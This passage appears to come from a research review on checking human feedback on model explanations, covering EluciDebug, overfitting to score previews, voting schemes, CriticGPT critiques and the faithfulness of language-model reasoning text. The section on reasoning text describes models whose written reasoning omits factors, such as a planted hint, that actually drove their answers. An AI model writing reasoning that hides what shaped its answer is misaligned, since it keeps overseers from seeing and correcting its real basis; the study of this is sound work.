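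Whichever method developers choose, they should keep the original explanations. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that rejected and unedited versions can serve as examples of bad explanations. Developers can also use the originals to check later whether an editor removed a mistake or a minority view.

### Undoing a correction after seeing its effect

People can't easily tell by themselves whether their feedback has worked. In a face-detection experiment published in 2026, Honeycutt and colleagues told some participants that the system was learning from their answers. These participants tended to agree that it used their feedback correctly (4.71 on a scale of 1 to 7), though the system had used none of it.

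In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues present EluciDebug, which they built partly to solve this problem. They argue that people should be able to see even the small effects of a correction, and to reverse any correction, since it may make the predictions worse. EluciDebug sorts messages into two folders. It shows every word the classifier uses as a pair of bars, one for each folder, and users can add or remove words and drag the bars up or down.

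The predictions update after each change. A green or red arrow shows whether the program has become more or less confident about a message, and a grey background marks messages that have just switched folders. Users can undo any number of changes. While someone is typing a new word, the program shows how many messages contain it, so they can tell whether it is too rare to matter before adding it.

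Undoing is easy because the program stores the user's opinion separately from the data. For a word w and a folder c, the classifier calculates

$$P(w\mid c)=\frac{p_{wc}+F_{wc}}{\sum_x p_{xc}+\sum_x F_{xc}}$$

F is how often the word occurs in the training messages for that folder, and p is the number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1. The sums run over all the words the classifier uses. Raising a word's bar raises its p. Suppose the classifier uses ten words that occur 90 times in total in the hockey messages, and "stanley" accounts for two of those. Its probability is (1 + 2) / (10 + 90) = 3%. If a user drags the bar until p is 7, the probability becomes (7 + 2) / (16 + 90) = 8.5%, and putting p back to 1 restores the original 3%. Developers who correct a neural network by retraining it have no such number to reset, so they have to keep a copy of the old model to be able to undo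 the correction.

Kulesza and colleagues tested the program on 77 people with little or no programming experience. The classifier started with only five messages about hockey and five about baseball, and participants had 30 minutes to improve it using 1,185 more messages. Forty people used EluciDebug, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages.

| | Labels only | EluciDebug |
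|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| F1 with the words in use during the session | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 with every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Score on a test of how the classifier works, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

During the session, people with EluciDebug built better classifiers with fewer actions than people who could only label messages. They also understood the classifier better, rated the program as slightly more helpful and did not report a heavier workload. But the program limited the labels-only group's classifiers to ten automatically chosen words, while the EluciDebug group's used about 36 on average by the end. When the researchers later removed the limit and used every word, the labels-only group's classifiers were better, because that group had labelled almost four times as many messages.

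The study shows that the features together help when labels are scarce. It can't show what the undo button or the arrows contributed, because the comparison group also lacked the explanations and the word-level corrections. The paper doesn't report how often anyone pressed undo or name a separate test set for its scores.

### When the preview points the wrong way

A preview that displays a score invites people to keep whatever raises it, and some changes raise a score by luck. Suppose the program measures accuracy on 100 reviews, and each change an annotator tries flips four of the predictions. If the changes are worthless, each flip is as likely to correct a mistake as to cause one. All four flips will be corrections one time in 16. Over 20 such changes, the chance that at least one of them seems to raise accuracy by four points is

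$$1-\left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^{20}\approx 72\%$$

The annotator keeps that change, though on average it will have no effect on new reviews. This kind of luck may explain the overfitting in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

A held-out test set removes this bias because nobody has used it to choose the changes. It has to stay hidden, because if developers report the test score after every session and let people revise their feedback, the test set becomes another preview. It also has to be large enough to measure accuracy precisely. For a classifier that is right 80% of the time, the typical sampling error is about four percentage points with 100 examples and less than one with 2,500.

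The preview can also make a good correction look bad, and hiding the test set doesn't prevent this. If the director's name still predicts the verdict in the reviews used to compute the score, removing the name lowers the score, and an annotator who trusts the score will put the shortcut back. Both the preview and the test set need examples where the shortcut fails, such as reviews of the same director's bad films.

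A list of changed predictions is harder to misread than a score. The annotator can open a message that has just switched folders and decide whether the new folder is right and the reason for it is sound. EluciDebug makes this possible by marking such messages with a grey background, though reading them takes longer than looking at a score.

### Proposing first, voting second

Judging can remove the sound features that a union wrongly includes, so it makes sense to use the union only to collect proposals. Suppose that five people look for shortcuts, and that anything at least one of them flags goes to five fresh reviewers. The reviewers vote on each flagged feature, and each of them is right 80% of the time. The chance that a majority of the reviewers is right is

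$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2+5(0.8)^4(0.2)+(0.8)^5\approx 0.942$$

With the same proposers as in the earlier example, a subtle shortcut has a 41% chance of being proposed. The model loses it if most reviewers then judge it correctly, so the overall chance of removal is 0.41 × 0.942 = 39%. A sound feature is just as likely to be proposed, but the model loses it only if most reviewers are wrong, so the chance is 0.41 × 0.058 = 2.4%.

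| | Obvious shortcut | Subtle shortcut | Sound feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five people proposes it | 99% | 41% | 41% |
| Most of the five reviewers agree | 93% | 39% | 2.4% |

For a model with two obvious shortcuts, three subtle ones and 20 sound features, this removes 3.0 shortcuts and 0.5 sound features on average. Removing every feature flagged by at least two of five people takes half as many people, but it removes fewer shortcuts and more sound features. The reviewers would vote on about 11 features, so the second stage takes about 57 answers.

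Reviewers can't catch a shortcut that nobody proposed, so the number of proposers limits how many shortcuts can be removed. With ten proposers instead of five, the chance of removing a subtle shortcut rises to 61%, while the chance of wrongly removing a sound feature rises only to 3.8%.

Nearly all of this improvement depends on the 80% figure. The proposers notice a subtle shortcut one time in ten, and the calculation assumes that reviewers recognise it eight times in ten once somebody points to it. That is plausible when people have simply overlooked the shortcut, but much less plausible when a word misleads them, because Qu and colleagues' participants looked directly at such words and got the direction right only half the time. The table keeps the reviewers at 80% for sound features and varies how often they recognise a subtle shortcut.

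| Reviewers who recognise a subtle shortcut | Chance that the model loses it |
|---|---|
| 80% | 39% |
| 60% | 28% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 30% | 7% |

The calculation also assumes that the proposers work independently of one another, that the reviewers do too, and that a reviewer's chance of being right doesn't depend on who flagged the feature or why. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because a sound feature that draws an objection probably looks wrong, and it will look wrong to the reviewers too.

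### What checking costs

In the study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, each person spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, when the reasons were checked, so checking added 58% to the work. Each judgement took less than half a minute on average, but every reason needed four. Editing would presumably take longer, since an editor also has to decide what is wrong with the reason and write a better one.

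Reviewers may also lean towards the answer they are checking. In the income study, people with little knowledge of the task were more likely to go along with a wrong prediction if it came with an explanation, though the evidence was weak. A flag could have the same effect on reviewers. Suppose that 30% of them accept whatever has been flagged, and the rest are right 80% of the time, as before. The share of subtle shortcuts the model loses barely changes, from 39% to 40%, but the chance of losing a sound feature rises from 2.4% to 16%, because reviewers who always agree can't stop a false flag.

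Developers can reduce this by asking reviewers for their own opinion before showing them the proposal. They can also mix in features that nobody flagged, so that appearing on the list is no longer a hint. Both measures add to the reviewers' work.

Checking may also affect what people think of the model. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), 153 crowdworkers viewed 90 photographs in which a supposed face detector had drawn boxes. Everyone said whether the boxes were right, and one group also corrected them. The researchers told that group that the system would learn from the corrections, but they had prepared all the boxes in advance. Eighteen of the results were wrong, and these errors became rarer, became more common or stayed equally common as the session went on.

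People who corrected the boxes thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less, even when it improved. The effect was small, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. The researchers suspect people remember a mistake better if they have had to fix it.

The two groups differed both in what they did and in what they believed about the system. In their 2026 paper, Honeycutt and colleagues tested the effects of action and belief separately, using a detector whose accuracy stayed the same. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference. People who corrected the boxes were still more likely to say that the detector had got worse, but their trust was no longer significantly lower. Trust also didn't fall significantly in the two text experiments, where people replaced the words a classifier had listed as its reasons.

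The warning therefore applies mainly to obvious errors, such as a box around a tree, and less to explanation feedback. None of these experiments asked anyone to review feedback. If fixing mistakes makes them more memorable, reviewing the same mistakes could strengthen that effect, but a preview that shows real improvement could offset it.

### Does checked feedback produce a better model?

None of these studies isolates the effect of verification on the updated model. Weber-Genzel and colleagues measured how many errors a second look finds. ECQA changed the instructions along with the explanations, EluciDebug combined its preview with several other features, and the systems in Honeycutt and colleagues' 2020 and 2026 experiments did not learn from the feedback.

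The experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could collect one set of feedback on a model with known shortcuts and make four versions of it: untouched, self-reviewed, judged and edited. They would then update a separate copy of the model with each version and test the copies on held-out examples where the shortcuts fail. Testing a preview would require a separate group of annotators, half of them with the preview switched off, because a preview changes the feedback while people are giving it.

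The comparison should also include a group that spends the extra hours collecting more feedback. In the 15 hours each VariErr annotator spent checking 500 items, they could have labeled and explained about 290 new ones at the same pace. To be worth the time, checked feedback on 500 items would have to work better than unchecked feedback on about 790.

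## Do the same limits hold for explanations written by language models?

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and anyone who can read can comment on it. If a sentence contains a wrong sum, the reader can point to it. This seems much easier than correcting a bar chart with a negative base chance.

Reasoning text is produced differently from a feature attribution, though. LIME gets its scores, however rough, by altering the model's inputs and measuring how its output changes. A language model writes its reasoning through the same process that produces its answer, without running such tests, so the text can omit factors that influenced the answer.

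Suppose a language model labels a film review negative because of the director's name, but writes that the script is dull and the acting wooden. A list of word scores would probably include the name, but the written explanation gives only two sound reasons, so the reader finds nothing to correct.

### Working notes

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's reasoning text is more like working notes than an explanation. The model reads everything written so far to produce the next token, and no other information carries over from one token to the next. They compare this to solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds and adding only one word each time. A person in that position would write down the results they needed later, skip most of the steps, and perhaps use abbreviations that nobody else understands.

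The paper illustrates both problems with a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number after the first is a sum of products of the earlier ones, so 42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. The program needs the whole list to find the next number, but the list doesn't show the rule. Another program could add 10 to each number before writing it down and subtract 10 when reading it back. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, but the program would still report 42. If a reader tried to help by correcting the 52 to 42, the program would report 32.

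This shows that working notes can mislead, but it doesn't show that language models write in code. The evidence on real models is mixed. Levy and colleagues cite experiments in which models left out factors that had changed their answers, ignored details in their own text, or learned to give right answers after irrelevant reasoning. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) also cite work in which the reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task well.

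Du and colleagues gave a small Qwen model 100 stories in which readers strongly agreed that the storyteller was in the wrong. The model took the opposite view in 37% of cases without a hint and in 95% with a hint suggesting that view. The hint accounted for most of the answers given with it. A reader who corrected the moral reasoning in those responses would have corrected the text without addressing the hint's influence.

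Developers can let the model continue from a corrected explanation, which changes its input and may change that one answer, or train it on many corrected explanations, which teaches it to write better ones. Training may also improve the answers, but developers have to test that separately, because penalties on attributions improved explanations more than behaviour.

### Which earlier step mattered?

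Three of the four researchers who proposed the whiteboard comparison had already tested how well people read such text. They took reasoning that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, wrote for school mathematics problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model write a later step again, always picking the most probable token to avoid randomness. A language model then rated how similar the old and new versions of the step were. If the two versions differed a lot, the researchers counted the deleted sentence as crucial to that step.

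Each of 80 participants answered 50 questions. For each question, they saw a problem, the reasoning up to a certain step, and four earlier sentences, and had to pick the one crucial sentence. As a hint, they also saw how the step would have begun without that sentence.

In one question, the step was "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4". The most popular choice, "Let me calculate 25% of 16", was correct. In another, the model worked out the price of 16 glasses, with a discount on every second one, and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" The most popular choice was the sentence where the model calculated the discounted price, but the crucial sentence was "Okay, let's see" at the start, without which the model went straight on to the total.

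| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Average participant | 29.0% |
| Average participant, DeepSeek-R1's texts | 37.8% |
| Average participant, Qwen3-32B's texts | 20.9% |
| Most popular answer, if at least 30% of people chose it | 40% |
| Most popular answer, if at least half chose it | 40% |

The best participant got 48% right. A background in science or technology, more education and more experience with AI made no significant difference, and neither did spending longer on a question.

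The paper's abstract gives 42% for the questions with high agreement, but the body gives 40% (10 questions). The 40% is probably right, because at least half of the participants agreed on 25 questions, and 42% of 25 isn't a whole number.

### Agreement without accuracy

Pooling the answers helped. The most popular choice was right 11 percentage points more often than the average participant, but it was still wrong more often than right. On 15 of the 25 questions with high agreement, at least 40 of the 80 people picked the same wrong sentence. People guessing independently would almost never agree that much, so the participants must have understood the text in much the same way, and their understanding usually didn't match the model's.

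On Qwen3-32B's texts, participants did worse than chance, so they must have favored certain wrong answers. Adding more people can't remove this shared part of annotators' error.

The test may have caused some of this. A question becomes much harder if one of the three wrong options looks essential to the calculation, and the paper doesn't mention balancing how tempting the wrong options were. With about 25 questions per model, a few such options could have lowered the score considerably. The gap between the two models may therefore reflect the particular questions as well as how each model writes.

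### What does it mean for a step to matter?

The experiment measured dependence only by deleting a sentence and checking how much a later step changed, but a model can often make up for a missing sentence. In a problem about sheep, people most often chose the sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many as Seattle. This counted as wrong because deleting the sentence didn't change the later step much. But the text repeats the fact just before that step, so these people had picked a fact that the step uses. Deleting "dull" from a film review has little effect for the same reason if "wooden" is still there.

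*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step is often not enough to produce a measurable effect, so it removes several steps at a time. But if two continuations are almost equally probable, even a trivial change to the text could change which one the model produces, which may be why "Okay, let's see" turned out to be crucial.

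Du and colleagues instead measure how much a step changes the chance that the model reaches its final answer. They call this the step's advantage:

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

Here s is the text so far and a is the next step. V(s) is the chance that the model reaches that answer when it continues from s, and Q(s,a) is the chance when it continues from s with a added. The researchers estimated these chances by having the model continue 50 times from each point. In one geometry problem, the model checked its work twice in nearly the same words. The first check changed nothing, but the second found a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%.

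In the experiment with the stories, 58% of the responses written without the cue contained at least one step that clearly shifted the chance by more than ten percentage points, compared with 15% of those written with it. The other steps may still have mattered, because a step can have zero advantage and be necessary. Du and colleagues describe a model that always evaluates a logical expression correctly. No single step raises its chance of success, but a mistake in one could make the answer wrong.

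Language models also struggled to pick out the important steps. The best of four Qwen models scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. After training on examples, the models reached roughly half of that maximum for responses with wrong final answers, but only 10% to 20% for responses with right ones.

People do much better when they only have to say whether a step is correct. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 participants read reasoning that GPT-5 had written in six formats, some of it with a planted error. In plain step-by-step text, they located the error 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of the correct texts. But they agreed only weakly on which step led most directly to the answer (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.11 and 0.37, depending on the format).

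These percentages rest on few answers. The 95.5% matches 21 out of 22, and the 7.7% is probably 2 out of 26. The comparison between formats is even weaker, because for factual questions the researchers planted errors in only two of the six formats. Participants' favourite format, which sets out a plan before carrying it out, had a higher rate of false alarms (19.2%) and a lower rate of located errors (57.1%).

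When people comment on reasoning text, their feedback therefore seems to be more reliable when they point out a wrong step than when they pick out a step as the reason for the model's answer. Pointing out a wrong step can fix a faulty calculation, but it can't reveal a shortcut that the model never wrote down.

### Can a model find what people leave out?

Models don't tire of adding comments, so in that respect they are better annotators than people. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise computer code. They paid experienced programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The programmers then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write the kind of critique that got high ratings.

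CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than programmers did working alone. The programmers spent a median of 50 minutes on each example, but the researchers think they found fewer bugs mainly because they made fewer comments. For bugs that ChatGPT had introduced itself, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. Longer critiques included more real problems but also more false ones, much as pooling many annotators' flags does. Programmers who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted its comments but less often added their own. The resulting critiques were about as thorough as the model's and contained fewer false problems. The programmers were mainly judging the model's proposals, which is easier than finding every fault themselves.

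CriticGPT also checked answers that a first reviewer had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person reviewed supposedly flawless answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the critiques, because the 24% covers only answers in which the model had flagged a problem, and the critiques may have influenced the people who read them.

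The researchers didn't train a model on feedback from people who had used CriticGPT. They assumed that finding more bugs would lead to better models, but warned that critics might introduce new, consistent biases into the feedback. The critiques also pointed out faults in code, so they are only indirect evidence about faults in the reasons a model gives.

Later results are less encouraging about helping people, though models may still benefit from critiques:

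- *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no overall advantage for simple forms of assistance in two studies with people. Showing arguments for both answers did help in one study when the model was wrong. The paper also reanalysed earlier, more positive results and found that people had probably contributed knowledge that the models lacked.
- *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that an assistant stopped helping as the people using it got better at the task.
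- *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) had a stronger model revise its answers to difficult science questions after reading a weaker model's critiques. Its accuracy on a single attempt barely rose, from 50.5% to 52.0%, but the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right went from 83.8% to 90.4%. Poor critiques weakened the effect.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) calls critics imperfect aids because they can invent problems. A critic could help with feedback on explanations by proposing features that people tend to miss, but someone would have to check the proposals.

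### Taking the marks from a model

Developers can also leave people out altogether. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) describes explanation-guided training in which a large language model, not an annotator, supplies the target score for each word. The method hides random sets of words in a sentence and records how probable the large model finds the correct label each time. It then looks for the word scores α that best account for the results:

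$$\alpha=\arg\min_{\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(z_i-\alpha^{\mathsf T}m_i\right)^2+\lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert^2,\qquad z_i=-\frac{1}{\log p_i}$$

Each of the n versions of the sentence has a list m_i with a 1 for each visible word and a 0 for each hidden word, so αᵀm_i is the sum of the visible words' scores. p_i is the probability of the correct label, and λ discourages large scores. The conversion from p to z gives the most weight to changes near certainty, so a fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.5 changes z about eight times as much as a fall from 0.5 to 0.1.

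The researchers also gave the large model a list of all the possible labels, because the usual methods favoured words that similar classes share. In a request to check an alarm, for example, "alarm" fits both the class for setting alarms and the class for looking them up, and only "check" distinguishes them. A classifier trained without attribution targets made most of its errors in classes whose important words overlapped like this.

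The method combines the new scores with LIME's and gradient-based scores by taking the average or the highest score for each word. A small model then learns to classify text while matching the combined scores. The paper reports better accuracy and robustness on three datasets.

Every word gets a score, so no word goes unmarked because an annotator was tired or missed it. But the scores show which words affect the large model's verdict, and some of those words may be irrelevant. If hiding a director's name lowers the large model's confidence in a positive verdict, the name gets a high score, and the small model learns to rely on it too. More complete feedback can therefore still teach the small model a shortcut, though a large model trained on a wide range of text may not share the accidental patterns of one small dataset.

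### Do several models make different mistakes?

Combining several models, like combining several people, helps only if they make different mistakes. Similar scores alone don't show that two methods share errors, because two accurate methods would also agree. For example, *Hybrid Attribution Priors* reports a correlation of 0.8 between LIME's and SHAP's word scores on a collection of questions from bank customers, which could mean that both methods are accurate or that they make the same mistakes. To tell which, researchers need features whose correct treatment they know, such as planted shortcuts.

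The experiment by Du and colleagues suggests one reason different readers could make the same errors. After training, their smallest model identified important steps about as well as one with roughly 16 times as many parameters. This may be because the text doesn't contain enough information, in which case adding more readers of the same text wouldn't help. But all their models came from the Qwen family, so we can't tell from this result whether another developer's models would detect something different.

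A single model's critique can also make people's judgements more alike. In a trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI-written critique of a conference submission, then rated the submission 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only four people, we can't tell whether the critique informed or anchored them. If it anchored them, their four ratings contain little more information than the critique.
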